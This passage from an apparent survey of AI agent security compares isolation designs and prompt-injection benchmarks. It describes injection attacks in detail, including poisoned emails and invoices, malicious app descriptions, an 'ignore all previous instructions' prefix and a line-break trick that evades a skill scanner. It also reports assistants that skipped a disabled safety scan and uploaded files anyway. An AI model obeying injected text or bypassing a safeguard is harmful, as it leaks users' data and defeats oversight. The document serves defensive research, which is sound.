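Container escape is the other attack that Li and colleagues leave out. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system. An app that exploits a flaw there can escape its container and read data in the others. Someone who already controls the operating system, such as a hacker or a dishonest cloud provider, can read that data without escaping a container.

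Containers are still useful. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of assistant security, cites an evaluation in which over 75% of hostile shell commands ran successfully on assistants without isolation. A container would limit the damage from many such commands, and escaping from one takes more skill than sending a poisoned email.

The survey covers a stronger kind of isolation, the trusted execution environment, in which the processor keeps the rest of the machine from reading or altering a program's memory. Newer Intel and AMD processors can protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) this way. They also support remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check, before sending any secrets, that the expected code is running on genuine hardware with known firmware.

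*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to assistants on phones and other personal devices. It uses an extension to Arm processors to put the assistant's main program, the language model and each third-party app into separate protected virtual machines. Each developer first loads a public image into its virtual machine, which then sends back a signed token proving what it is running. The developer checks the token before sending the valuable parts, such as model weights or private code. The virtual machines exchange messages through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read.

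With this design, an attacker who takes over the operating system still can't look inside the other virtual machines. The design also reduces the amount of code that everyone has to trust. Protection depends on a program of about 27,000 lines, along with the hardware and other firmware, rather than on the hypervisor that normally manages virtual machines, which has about 300,000 lines.

| Threat | ACE's containers | AgenTEE's hardware protection |
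|---|---|---|
| An app tries to read another app's memory | Blocked unless the app escapes its container | Blocked |
| An attacker controls the operating system | Not covered | Memory of the virtual machines stays protected |
| Someone swaps a component for a modified one | Not covered | Attestation reveals the change |
| Side channels | Not covered | Physical attacks and leaks through the processor's internals not covered |
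| Injected text misleads a model | Can't add steps to the plan | Not covered |
| An app returns a false answer | Not covered | Not covered |

Abdollahi and colleagues mainly aim to protect developers, who may not trust one another or the device's owner. They assume that users trust their own device. What users type still passes through the device's ordinary software, so a hacker who controlled the operating system could read their requests and probably the answers. ACE and IsolateGPT instead protect users from app developers. Abdollahi and colleagues' design would shield a malicious QuickRide from inspection in its virtual machine just as it would an honest MetroHail, and QuickRide could still send false information over a secure channel.

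Attestation doesn't prevent models from being hijacked either. It proves that the right program started, but a poisoned email can still mislead the model inside it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), on assistants in large computing centers, points out that injected text can take control of an assistant with valid credentials. The assistant can then send data out inside its normal encrypted traffic to a language model, where standard monitoring tools have trouble spotting it.

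Hardware protection seems to add only a modest delay so far. Abdollahi and colleagues report that AgenTEE was at most 5.15% slower than ordinary processes, with the median time for a chatbot's answer rising from 93.45 to 98.25 seconds in the worst case. But Arm hardware with this extension wasn't yet on sale, so they used a prototype on a small development board. They also timed only the exchange between the assistant and its model, not calls to third-party apps, and their models were far smaller than those Li and colleagues used for planning.

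Cloud services might benefit more than phones, because the company that hosts a model can read what reaches it, as OpenAI could in the tests of IsolateGPT. ACE's planners send the model less than IsolateGPT's spokes do, because they need only the request and the app descriptions, not the user's files. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that uses protected virtual machines to isolate assistants, models and user data from one another on shared servers. If a company ran ACE on such a platform, users could verify that the orchestrator was the published one, and the company's own administrators would find it much harder to read the data passing through.

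## Handling tasks that depend on what an app returns

A planner that must finish before any app runs can't plan for a request such as "do what Bob's email asks". ACE could write a line that fetches the email, but the next line depends on whether Bob wants a file, a meeting or a payment, and ACE never gives its planner the email's text.

Most requests depend less heavily on app outputs. Sometimes the output is only data, as when an assistant loads a file and summarizes it, taking the same two steps whatever the file contains. Sometimes the output selects a branch already in the plan, as when ACE checked whether Bob and Alice live in the same city. Bob's email is harder because the assistant has to add new steps based on the output.

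Ordinary errors can also call for new steps. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly from NVIDIA, describes an assistant that has to plot last week's sales from a billing service. It calls the web address in its plan and learns that the service has moved to a new address. With a fixed plan, it can only repeat the failing call. A planner could write a branch for this error in advance, but not for every possible error, and in debugging, each fix changes what goes wrong next.

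Benchmarks contain few tasks that depend on what an app returns. Xiang and colleagues count 6 among the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a popular test of assistants under injection attacks. A design could fail all 6 and lose only about six percentage points, so a good AgentDojo score is weak evidence that a fixed plan would handle real work.

### What ACE and IsolateGPT allow

ACE handles data and branches but not new steps, because no model reads an output to decide what happens next.

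IsolateGPT is more permissive. The model in the email spoke reads Bob's message, writes steps to carry it out, and sends the hub requests for anything it needs from other apps. This could complete Bob's request, but the user then has to distinguish Bob's instructions from an attacker's.

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this on IsolateGPT under its earlier name, SecGPT. In their test, the user asked the assistant to read emails about company budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. One email, from an attacker, contained an instruction to send all the budgets to an outsider called Mallory. The hub's plan already included tools for reading and sending email, so SecGPT treated the email to Mallory as expected. The user approved it, and the budgets leaked. The test confirms that IsolateGPT's plan comparison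 can miss an attack that uses only the task's own apps. It doesn't show how often people would agree to email a stranger, because the researchers staged the user's approval.

### f-Secure: planning from trusted results

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a system called f-Secure. It plans one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does, but hides untrusted results from the planner. Each round works as follows:

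1. The planner, a language model, reads the user's request, the steps so far and any trusted results. It writes one more step, which names a tool or model to run and refers to earlier results by number.
2. A security monitor checks the step's format and sends a malformed step back to the planner.
3. The executor, which is fixed code, replaces the references with the actual data and runs only the tool that the step names. For a step such as summarizing a file, it starts a separate model that sees only that step's data.
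4. The monitor labels the result. A result counts as trusted only if everything that went into it was trusted.
5. The monitor shows the planner the trusted parts of the result. For the rest, the planner sees only a reference number.

The user decides which outside sources to trust. In the budget example, the user trusts coworkers, so the planner receives their two budgets of $724 and $1,024 and notifies the manager, but it never receives the attacker's email. Trust labels also stay with data through several steps. When a user appended an untrusted medical file to a trusted clinical one, the combined file was labeled untrusted.

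f-Secure can therefore do what Bob's email asks, provided the user has marked Bob as trusted, which ACE can't do at all. But that trust covers everything in Bob's messages, including text he has forwarded from someone else and anything sent by a person who has taken over his account. If Bob is untrusted, the planner can't even use his message to choose between two known steps, so f-Secure is stricter than ACE about branches.

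Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao prove a guarantee about the steps. Let q be the user's request, π the sequence of steps, and Q₁ and Q₂ two versions of all the information the system can reach. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the same trusted information, then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

An attacker who rewrites every untrusted email therefore doesn't change the probability of any sequence of steps. The attacker can still change the data behind the references, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also seems to need an exception for when a step fails, because the planner then writes a new step, so an attacker who can make a tool fail may affect the plan. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao exclude attacks that stop a component from working.

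They also treat app descriptions as trusted, so the planner would read QuickRide's instruction to leave out MetroHail. Li and colleagues therefore credit f-Secure with protection against only the weak attacker. They give it no credit for privacy, probably because its labels record whether data is trustworthy but not whether it is secret.

The 2024 tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, and a separate set of ordinary tasks. The table gives the share of basic InjecAgent attacks that succeeded and the share of multi-tool tasks completed correctly.

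| Model | Attacks, no defense | Attacks, f-Secure | Tasks, no defense | Tasks, SecGPT | Tasks, f-Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 0% | 71.4% | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.7% | 0% | 90.5% | 66.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.9% | 0% | 61.9% | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.4% | 0% | 100% | 57.1% | 95.2% |

The zeros in the attack test were close to certain in advance, because the researchers labeled every tool output as untrusted and the planner never saw an injection. The task scores are harder to interpret because f-Secure normally trusts data from its own tools. If the researchers kept that setting for the ordinary tasks, the planner could read the results it needed. The attack results and task scores would then come from different configurations, and the table wouldn't show how many tasks f-Secure completes when it hides tool outputs from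 the planner.

### CaMeL and the two-model pattern

CaMeL, the 2025 defense by Debenedetti and colleagues, follows the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted content, which is instead read by a quarantined model that can't call tools.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to John Doe, whose address is in a message from Alice. The privileged model might write a program like this simplified one:

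```
msg = find_message(sender="Alice")
addr = extract(msg, "John Doe's email address")
send_email(to=addr, attachment="report.pdf")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches Alice's message. The second gives the message to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with CaMeL's source and reader tags and does not show it to the privileged model. Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks those tags against the email policy. If Alice's message contained an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, it might mislead the quarantined model, but the model could only return a wrong address.

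The program can also test an extracted value in an if-statement, so CaMeL handles branches. But it can't add new steps, as Xiang and colleagues point out, because the program is fixed once it starts. A planner could partly get around this by writing several branches in advance, such as one for sending a file and another for booking a meeting, and having the quarantined model classify Bob's email as one or the other. An attacker who controlled the email could then choose which branch runs but couldn't add a new one.

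CaMeL protects less than ACE against attacks through app descriptions. According to Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, ACE extended the separation to the names, descriptions and schemas of installed tools, which CaMeL's planner can see. Tests with CaMeL's policy checks turned off showed that it also relies heavily on them.

Much therefore depends on the quality of the policies. Xiang and colleagues examine CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's money-transfer tool, which allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user and the recipient may see all the information in the transfer. The policy blocks payment of a bill that arrived by email, even if the user requests it, because the account details come from the bill. It also doesn't restrict the amount. If a user asks the assistant to pay Joe back for a bouquet and the assistant looks up the price online, a malicious web page can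 inflate the price, and the policy still allows the payment.

### Changing a value and leaving the steps alone

In the bouquet example, the attacker doesn't add, remove or reorder any step. Girrens and Wang give a more serious example. On Monday, a user asks an assistant to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice, and it transfers the money to the attacker. The invoice needs no hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing.

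An attacker can also exploit a plan's branches. If a plan notifies the manager whenever a budget exceeds $1,000, a fake email about a $5,000 budget triggers the notification. A plan with n separate yes-or-no conditions has at most 2ⁿ paths, and the attacker can choose only among those that depend on data they control. The danger depends on what the branches do. A false notification is a nuisance, but an attacker has a reason to trigger a branch that approves a refund.

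Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, addresses both problems by labeling each value with how trustworthy and how secret it is. A value from an untrusted source can't go into a call that requires trusted inputs, and a branch that depends on an untrusted value can't contain that kind of call. SPA checks these rules before the plan runs. It stores results from earlier requests with their labels, and later planners see only a short description of each result. On Tuesday, the planner could learn that an Acme invoice exists without reading it, and the check would stop the payment.

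The tests ran on AgentDojo and on a version that Girrens and Wang extended to several requests in a row. With the checks on, the attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% on the extended version. But SPA also completed far fewer tasks with the checks on. On AgentDojo, its completion rate was 29.0%, compared with 53.0% without them, and on the extended version it was 35.3%, compared with 62.5%. This was mostly because the checks rejected plans that passed outside data to sensitive tools. A genuine invoice also contains an account number from outside, and the labels can't distinguish it from a fraudulent one. The user would have to confirm the number or mark Acme as trusted.

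*PlanGuard* (2026) proposes a looser check. An isolated planner reads only the user's request and the tool definitions, and lists the calls it expects. PlanGuard blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is listed but the values differ, a language model judges whether the call fits what the user wanted. This would probably catch a transfer to Mallory when the user had named Joe. It can't help much with the invoice, because the request contains no account number to compare.

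Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program before each risky read. For a question about a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the revenue column of a table and ignore the rest of the page. That would keep out instructions and unrelated figures, though anyone who controls the table could still supply a false number.

### Changing the plan within limits

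Several members of the ACE group have since built a system that changes its plan partway through (*Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026). It uses teams of agents, each with its own model and tools, which play much the same role as IsolateGPT's spokes. A trusted orchestrator runs the plan one agent at a time and passes results between agents. The user lists the capabilities that the task may use, and each agent has a list of the other agents that may receive its output.

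When an agent fails, Kaer needs to give the planner the reason without passing on text the agent wrote. The agent picks from a fixed list of 13 failure conditions, such as a service refusing access, a missing file, or a task that needs a capability the agent lacks. The planner receives only the selected conditions, with suggested remedies. The agent can also write a progress report, but the orchestrator returns it only to that agent, and only if it tries again.

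The planner repairs the plan with seven operations. It can rerun a step, rewrite its instructions, change its capabilities or its agent, add a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. It can't change completed steps. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if every agent has the capabilities its step needs, the task's policy allows those capabilities, and each output goes only to permitted agents. A repair that needs a capability outside the policy goes to the user. Each task allows a limited number of repairs, so an agent can't keep the system replanning forever.

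In one example, a malicious coding agent reports a failure. If it could write freely, it would tell the planner to run a script that sends secret keys to an outside address. In Kaer, it can only choose a condition to report, such as missing data, and the planner decides where else to look.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks they designed to require replanning and 14 attacks by a malicious file-reading agent. They compared it with Magentic-One, which replans freely and has no defense, and ControlValve, an earlier defense that limits replanning to a policy it generates at the start.

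| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Tasks completed without attacks, Sol | Tasks completed without attacks, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | Not given here | Not given here |

Kaer's designers wrote the tests, which are small. But the tests cover the kind of task that AgentDojo mostly lacks, and a system with a fixed plan would complete few of them.

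Kaer gives up part of ACE's guarantee in exchange. No app output can add a step to an ACE plan, but in Kaer, a malicious agent can prompt the planner to add a search by claiming that it couldn't find some information. It can't dictate the search. With each failure, it can report any combination of the 12 conditions available to it, out of 13, which allows 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different messages, far too few to spell out an email address. But if the planner reacts predictably, the agent could lead it into a longer plan than the task needs.

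Kaer also assumes that its registry of agents and capabilities is trustworthy, so it doesn't address the malicious descriptions that ACE's abstract planner was designed to withstand. Nor does it check whether an agent's output is true, and most of the attacks that succeeded went through unverified outputs. When Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check the outputs, the share of attacks blocked in a further test rose from about 87% to 96.8% on both models. The added model reads untrusted text, but it can only accept an output or trigger a repair.

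Bob's email would still be hard to handle. An agent that reads it and finds that Bob wants a meeting could report that it lacks a capability, but the failure condition doesn't identify which one, so the planner would have to guess from the list of agents.

| Design | Output selects a branch | Output calls for new steps | App descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Fixed code follows the branch | Not possible | Hidden from the abstract planner |
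| IsolateGPT | A model decides | A model in the spoke writes them, and the user approves transfers between apps | The planner reads them and assumes vetting |
| f-Secure | The planner decides, from trusted data only | The planner writes them, from trusted data only | Trusted |
| CaMeL | Fixed code follows the branch | Not possible | Visible to the planner |
| Kaer | The plan has no branches | The planner adds them after a reported failure, within a policy | Trusted |

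### When a failure removes a safeguard

Replanning can also do harm when nobody injects an instruction. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. An attacker makes the scanner unavailable, for instance by using up a request quota that several programs share. The assistant looks for another way to finish and uploads the report unscanned.

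One study tested seven models on file changes, uploads and database queries. When a fault affected the safeguard, the assistant continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the fault was random. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the assistant still completed the task, so the user would have had no reason to suspect a problem. In a further study, assistants planned unprotected actions in 68 runs even after receiving a genuine report that the check had failed.

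Kaer's rules wouldn't necessarily prevent this. They govern which capabilities an agent may use and where its output may go, but they don't require a scan before an upload. If a scanner failed, the planner could remove the scan and still have a valid plan.

Ma and colleagues' defense, ARGUS, enforces the requirement on the action instead of the plan. Trusted rules require a scan of the current version of a file before it is uploaded, and ARGUS checks for that scan immediately before any tool uploads the file. The assistant may use a different scanner, but it can't skip the scan, and changing the file afterward makes the old scan invalid. A third of the 864 runs lacked this enforcement, and all 97 violations occurred in those runs. Someone has to write the rules in advance, which is practical for a company's upload policy but less so for whatever Bob might ask.

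### Reading first, then doing less

Another approach lets the model read Bob's email and plan freely, but limits what it can do afterward. FIDES, for example, labels the planner's context according to everything the planner has read. Once the context includes an untrusted email, FIDES blocks calls that require a trusted context.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for a strict version of this idea. If, at the first untrusted read, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse, the protection holds however the model behaves. The result covers injections that aim at a single call on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model whose obedience to the injection depends on a secret, or a tool whose reply depends on the call it receives. The rule is also very restrictive in practice, since an assistant that had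 read Bob's email could draft a reply but probably not send it.

The user can restore some of this ability by approving what Bob asked for. Xiang and colleagues propose that the model first list any instructions it is going to follow. Fixed code then traces each one to its source, and the system either rejects those from outside or asks the user about them. A second model could reduce the number of questions by judging whether a new step fits the task, provided it receives only a structured record of the steps, not the email itself. The researchers present this as a research direction and haven't tested it.

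Approval can fail even when the user reads carefully. Xiang and colleagues describe a developer who asks an assistant to investigate a bug report. The report includes a command for reproducing the bug that downloads and runs a program. The command looks relevant to the task but may also steal every password on the machine, and developers fall for this even when they work without an assistant.

ACE users can already handle Bob's email in two requests. The first displays the email, and in the second the user types what they want done. The planner then works from the user's own words, unless the user pastes in Bob's text.

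## Testing whether the isolation holds

A design's test results depend on which attacks the testers try. Wu et al. and Li et al. both relied mainly on InjecAgent, a public benchmark of indirect prompt injections, and reported good results. But InjecAgent covers none of the three attacks on IsolateGPT's hub.

### What InjecAgent measures

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each request needs one app that fetches text an outsider could have written, such as a product review, a shared note or an email. In one case, the user asks whether a dentist has any good reviews on Teladoc, a health service. The app returns a review in which an attacker has written an instruction to book an appointment.

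In 510 of the cases, the attacker tries to harm the user directly, such as by sending money or unlocking the user's front door. In the other 544, the attacker tries to steal data, such as medical records or saved payment methods. Li and colleagues counted 52 attacker apps when they adapted the benchmark for ACE, fewer than the 62 that Zhan and colleagues report, so some instructions probably use the same app.

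InjecAgent starts when the user's app has just returned the poisoned text and records what the model does next, rather than running a whole task. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the model calls the harmful app, while a theft succeeds only if the model makes two calls, one to get the data and one to send it to the attacker. The apps are simulated, and GPT-4 makes up the stolen data. Zhan and colleagues exclude invalid outputs, such as a malformed reply or a repeat of the first call, from the success rate.

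In the benchmark's basic version, the poisoned field contains only the attacker's instruction, while the enhanced version adds a fixed sentence before it telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. When a prompt told GPT-4 how to use tools, it followed the attacker in 24% of valid cases in the basic version and 47% in the enhanced one. A GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to call tools followed the attacker in only about 7% of cases in either version. Across models, attacks worked better in fields that can hold almost any text, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event.

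### IsolateGPT's results

Wu and colleagues used the enhanced version and added 544 cases in which the attacker wants data from the assistant's own memory instead of from another app, for a total of 1,598 attacks. They ran each one on IsolateGPT and on VanillaGPT, their assistant without isolation, with GPT-4 in both, and reset the system between attacks.

| Attack | Cases | Succeeded on VanillaGPT | Led to a permission dialog on IsolateGPT |
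|---|---|---|---|
| Financial harm | 153 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Physical harm | 170 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Harm to data security | 187 | 29.0% | 8.6% |
| Theft of financial data from an app | 102 | 33.0% | 19.1% |
| Theft of physical data from an app | 187 | 33.0% | 15.2% |
| Theft of other data from an app | 255 | 35.9% | 13.6% |
| Theft of financial data from memory | 102 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Theft of physical data from memory | 187 | 5.6% | 5.1% |
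| Theft of other data from memory | 255 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| All attacks | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks reached their goal, while on IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a dialog asking the user for permission. Whether those attacks succeeded depended on the user's answer, so Wu and colleagues give no success rate for IsolateGPT. The rate could range from 0%, if the user always refuses, to at most 7.6%, if the user always agrees.

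The real success rate could be close to the upper limit. If IsolateGPT's users refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did (13.6% of the time), up to 6.6% of the attacks would succeed. That is about a third of the rate on VanillaGPT, so isolation seems to help even when users pay little attention. One likely reason is that the model in a spoke has to ask the hub for the harmful app, and many injected instructions may fail to make it do so.

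Every one of these dialogs warned that the request was unexpected. The benchmark makes these requests easy to flag because each user request needs one app and the attack needs a different one, so the attacker's request falls outside the hub's plan almost by definition. The email that leaked company budgets to Mallory got no warning because it used only apps already in the plan.

Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the warning appears for legitimate requests. A hub that put a warning on every dialog would score 100% on this test too, and users would soon learn to ignore it. Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary tasks that required several apps to cooperate, so they could have measured the false alarm rate by counting the warnings there.

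Many of the attacks on the assistant's memory may have failed because they asked for data under the wrong name. Wu and colleagues explain that the injected instructions use the name an app would use, while the memory may store the data under a shorter label. An attacker who knew the memory's labels might do much better than the table suggests. The added cases also lower both averages. On the original 1,054 cases alone, about 29% of attacks succeeded on VanillaGPT and about 11% led to a dialog on IsolateGPT.

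### The four case studies

Wu and colleagues also ran the four scenarios that had gone wrong on VanillaGPT on IsolateGPT. In two of them, the fare comparison and the symptom check, IsolateGPT's structure prevented the harm without help from the user. In the symptom check, the hub sent the symptoms only to the symptom checker, and the answer contained no fiction.

The symptom case could have gone differently, because the hub's planner also reads the instruction in the fiction app's description. The planner did not follow it this time, but Planner Manipulation later exploited the same weakness.

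The other two outcomes depended on the user. In the email theft, the hijacked email app needed consent to reach the cloud drive, and the user refused. In the flight booking, the hub was about to give Travel Mate personal details the user had earlier given to Health Companion, and the user refused. Travel Mate then received only the cities and the date, and replied that it needed more information.

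A real user probably wouldn't refuse in the flight case. Travel Mate needed the user's name and email address, and the refusal withheld those along with his heart surgery. Someone in a hurry might well agree to share all three to avoid typing the name and address again. Wu and colleagues accept the extra typing as necessary for security. A dialog that let the user approve each item separately would reduce it.

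### Why ACE scored 100%

InjecAgent starts after an app has replied, but by then ACE has finished planning. Li and colleagues therefore gave ACE the user's original request, let it plan and run the task, and checked whether any attacker app ran. No attacker app ran in any of the 1,054 cases, whichever models they used for planning and matching.

This result follows almost directly from the design. An attacker app could run only if the concrete planner matched it to a placeholder meant for the user's own task. The wording of the injection doesn't affect that match, so trying 62 different instructions adds little information. The test does show that the code works as described, but not how ACE would cope with an attacker who targets something other than the plan.

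Li and colleagues also ran Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on ten kinds of assistant, with 50 user requests. In 2,000 trials, ACE called an attacker app three times, including the market analysis tool described earlier. Each time, the app suited the user's request and the injected text did not affect the choice. In practice, then, the test mostly measures how often ACE picks an attacker app by accident.

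For comparison, the researchers tested StruQ, a defense that trains a model to tell marked instructions from marked data. A small model trained this way (Mistral-7B) followed 7% of InjecAgent's injections. Unlike ACE's score, StruQ's depends on how well the model resists instructions injected into the text it reads.

An assistant can also get a perfect security score while failing its tasks, even by refusing every request. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues state that they judged security only by whether an attacker app ran, not by whether the user's app worked. If ACE can't find a suitable app and gives up, the poisoned reply never arrives and the case still counts as secure. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ACE failed to match the expected app in about a third of the cases.

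Li and colleagues also report that ACE stopped all three of their own attacks with every model they tried. These attacks are a more relevant test than InjecAgent because they target a hub. But the researchers designed them to exploit IsolateGPT and then built ACE to stop them, so this result is the least a reader should expect.

### Why the benchmark missed the attacks on the hub

InjecAgent changes only what an app returns. Its apps have accurate names, descriptions and schemas, so it can't show whether a system is vulnerable to Planner Manipulation, in which QuickRide's description makes the planner drop MetroHail.

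InjecAgent also counts only unwanted calls. In Execution Manager Hijack, the assistant calls only the two apps that the user asked for, then reports a false fare for MetroHail, so InjecAgent would count the attack as a failure. In a related case from the benchmark, a poisoned note contained a request to give a stranger access to the user's smart lock, and one model quoted the request to the user as an ordinary note. Zhan and colleagues class this as an unsuccessful attack, which is reasonable when the attacker wants the lock opened, but less so when the attacker wants the user to believe something false.

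Execution Flow Disruption, which makes the assistant give up, would show up even less in the benchmark's results. An assistant that stops and apologizes hasn't called a harmful app, so the benchmark counts the attack as a failure. If the reply has no real content, the benchmark may exclude the case as invalid.

Finally, each user request in InjecAgent needs a single app, so the benchmark can't reproduce the attacks on the hub, which harmed an honest app doing part of the same job. This is more a limitation of how Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the benchmark than a flaw in it. Zhan and colleagues built InjecAgent to test whether a model obeys instructions in fetched text, and it tests that well.

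### A broader test

A tester could start with a task that needs at least two apps, such as the fare comparison, and make one of them malicious. The malicious app should attack through each field it controls: its name, description, schema, output and error messages. Changing one field at a time shows which ones the attack works through. Changing only the output simulates the weak attacker, and changing all the fields at once simulates the strong one.

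Each run with a malicious app needs a matching run in which the same app is benign. Comparing the two reveals harm that serves any of the attacker's four goals, including harm that involves no unwanted call.

| Attacker's goal | What to check in the fare comparison |
|---|---|
| Planning integrity | The plan still includes every app that it includes when QuickRide is honest |
| Execution integrity | MetroHail receives the right addresses, and the answer shows the fare that MetroHail returned |
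| Execution availability | The user gets MetroHail's fare even if QuickRide fails |
| Execution privacy | A fake secret planted in the user's data never reaches QuickRide or an outside server |

The tester should look for these effects in the system itself, because a hijacked assistant may give a false account of what it did. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues did this in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), using small programs inside the Linux kernel that record events such as file writes and network traffic. They watched the events as they happened, since an assistant might undo an action before the test ends.

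#### Counting useful work

Reporting successful attacks and completed tasks separately can mislead, as the ACE scores show. A better measure is how often the assistant completes the user's task and the attack fails in the same run. Runs in which the system gives up don't count as successes, and neither do runs in which it finishes the task but leaks a file.

If a design depends on permission dialogs, the tester can run every case twice, once approving everything and once refusing everything. These runs give the worst and best possible security. The tester should also run legitimate tasks while refusing everything, since a user who does this will be safe but get little done. When nobody is attacking, the tester should count the dialogs and warnings that appear.

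#### Letting the attacker adapt

InjecAgent's enhanced version uses one fixed sentence, and Zhan and colleagues concede that a developer could filter it out. A real attacker would notice the filter and reword the sentence. A defense that stops a published list of attacks may therefore stop only the attacks on that list.

Recent research suggests that defenses often fail against stronger attacks. *ACE* cites a 2025 evaluation in which defenses that train the model, a group that includes StruQ, failed against attacks that search automatically for effective wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defense, bypass protections against both jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections. ToolHijacker and the attack by Dai, Sun and Tao similarly tune an app's description on a stand-in system.

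An adaptive attacker needs a different approach for each design. Against IsolateGPT, better wording could help, because models read app descriptions and replies. An attacker could also make a request look like part of the user's task, so that the warning never appears. Against ACE, rewording an injection can't add a step to the plan, so the attacker would do better to describe an app so that it matches common placeholders, declare few privileges, or return a false value of the right type. Nobody has published a test of ACE against an attacker who tries all of these, though we could learn something new from one.

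The attacker should know how the system works, since anyone can install the public code of IsolateGPT or ACE and practice on it.

#### Repeating the runs

Models don't give the same answer every time, so one failed attack proves little. Suppose an attack fails in all n independent runs. A tester can then find the highest success rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

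After 100 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and an attacker can keep trying. If each email independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 64%.

By this formula, ACE's 1,054 clean results would put the rate below about 0.3%. But the cases aren't independent, because they reuse the same 17 requests. The formula also covers only attacks like those in the benchmark, which doesn't include malicious descriptions.

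Pirch and colleagues tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. This is a sensible way to show that a system is vulnerable, but it can't show that one is safe, because an attack that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row in about a third of tests.

They also restored each system to a saved clean state before every attack, so that one test couldn't affect the next. This makes results repeatable, but it hides attacks that take several requests to work. The untested attack through the hub's memory is one of these, because a reset between requests would erase the malicious text. A full test therefore needs some sessions with several requests and no reset between them.

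### Isolation in agents people already use

Pirch and colleagues applied parts of this approach to four open-source agents in May 2026. The best known, OpenClaw, had about 366,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents run on the user's own computer and can reach files, email and other accounts. Users extend them with skills, which are instructions and sometimes code from other developers. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills, so it is realistic here to assume that an attacker controls an app.

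None of the four agents isolates its tools from one another. Like VanillaGPT, they all keep tool outputs in one shared model context, and Pirch and colleagues saw no attempt to change this.

They then tried 16 attacks on each agent, coming either from a malicious skill or from another person who could message the agent. Some attacks didn't apply because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

| Agent | Main emphasis | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
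|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | A protective container around OpenClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A small amount of code | 7 | 8 | 1 |

NemoClaw's results show why a container around the whole assistant isn't enough. The container stopped attackers from overwriting the agent's code and collecting stored passwords. But a malicious skill could still read another skill's private log and write to the agent's memory, because everything inside the container shared the same space. These two attacks crossed between apps, which is where IsolateGPT and ACE put the boundary. They also worked on OpenClaw and Nanobot, and neither applied to IronClaw.

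Two attacks worked on all four agents. One let a person who could message the agent read another user's conversations. The other made the agent message outsiders, although its designers had built it to reply only to people who had written to it.

OpenClaw's check for dangerous skills was also easy to evade. It detected a Python-style `eval` call only when both parentheses were on the same line, so an attacker could avoid detection by adding a line break. IsolateGPT relies on reviewers to vet apps before users install them, and a review based on checks like this one would not stop a moderately careful attacker.

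The researchers used an open model from the Qwen family for the main tests, and repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most still worked, sometimes after rewording. With GPT-5.5, the attempt to steal another user's conversations failed within the researchers' token limit. They conclude that the weaknesses lie mainly in how the agents are built. Their tests used the recommended default settings and left out hosted assistants and coding tools, whose makers control the environment more tightly.

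As a remedy, Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, or running each skill in a fresh context with narrow permissions. This is close to one of IsolateGPT's spokes. They also suggest summarizing or cleaning a tool's output before another tool receives it. If a language model did the cleaning, Wang and colleagues' objection to using models as inspectors would apply.

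## Measuring delay, cost and failed tasks

Wu and colleagues ran IsolateGPT and VanillaGPT on the same 103 queries from four test sets that LangChain publishes. Both systems used the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

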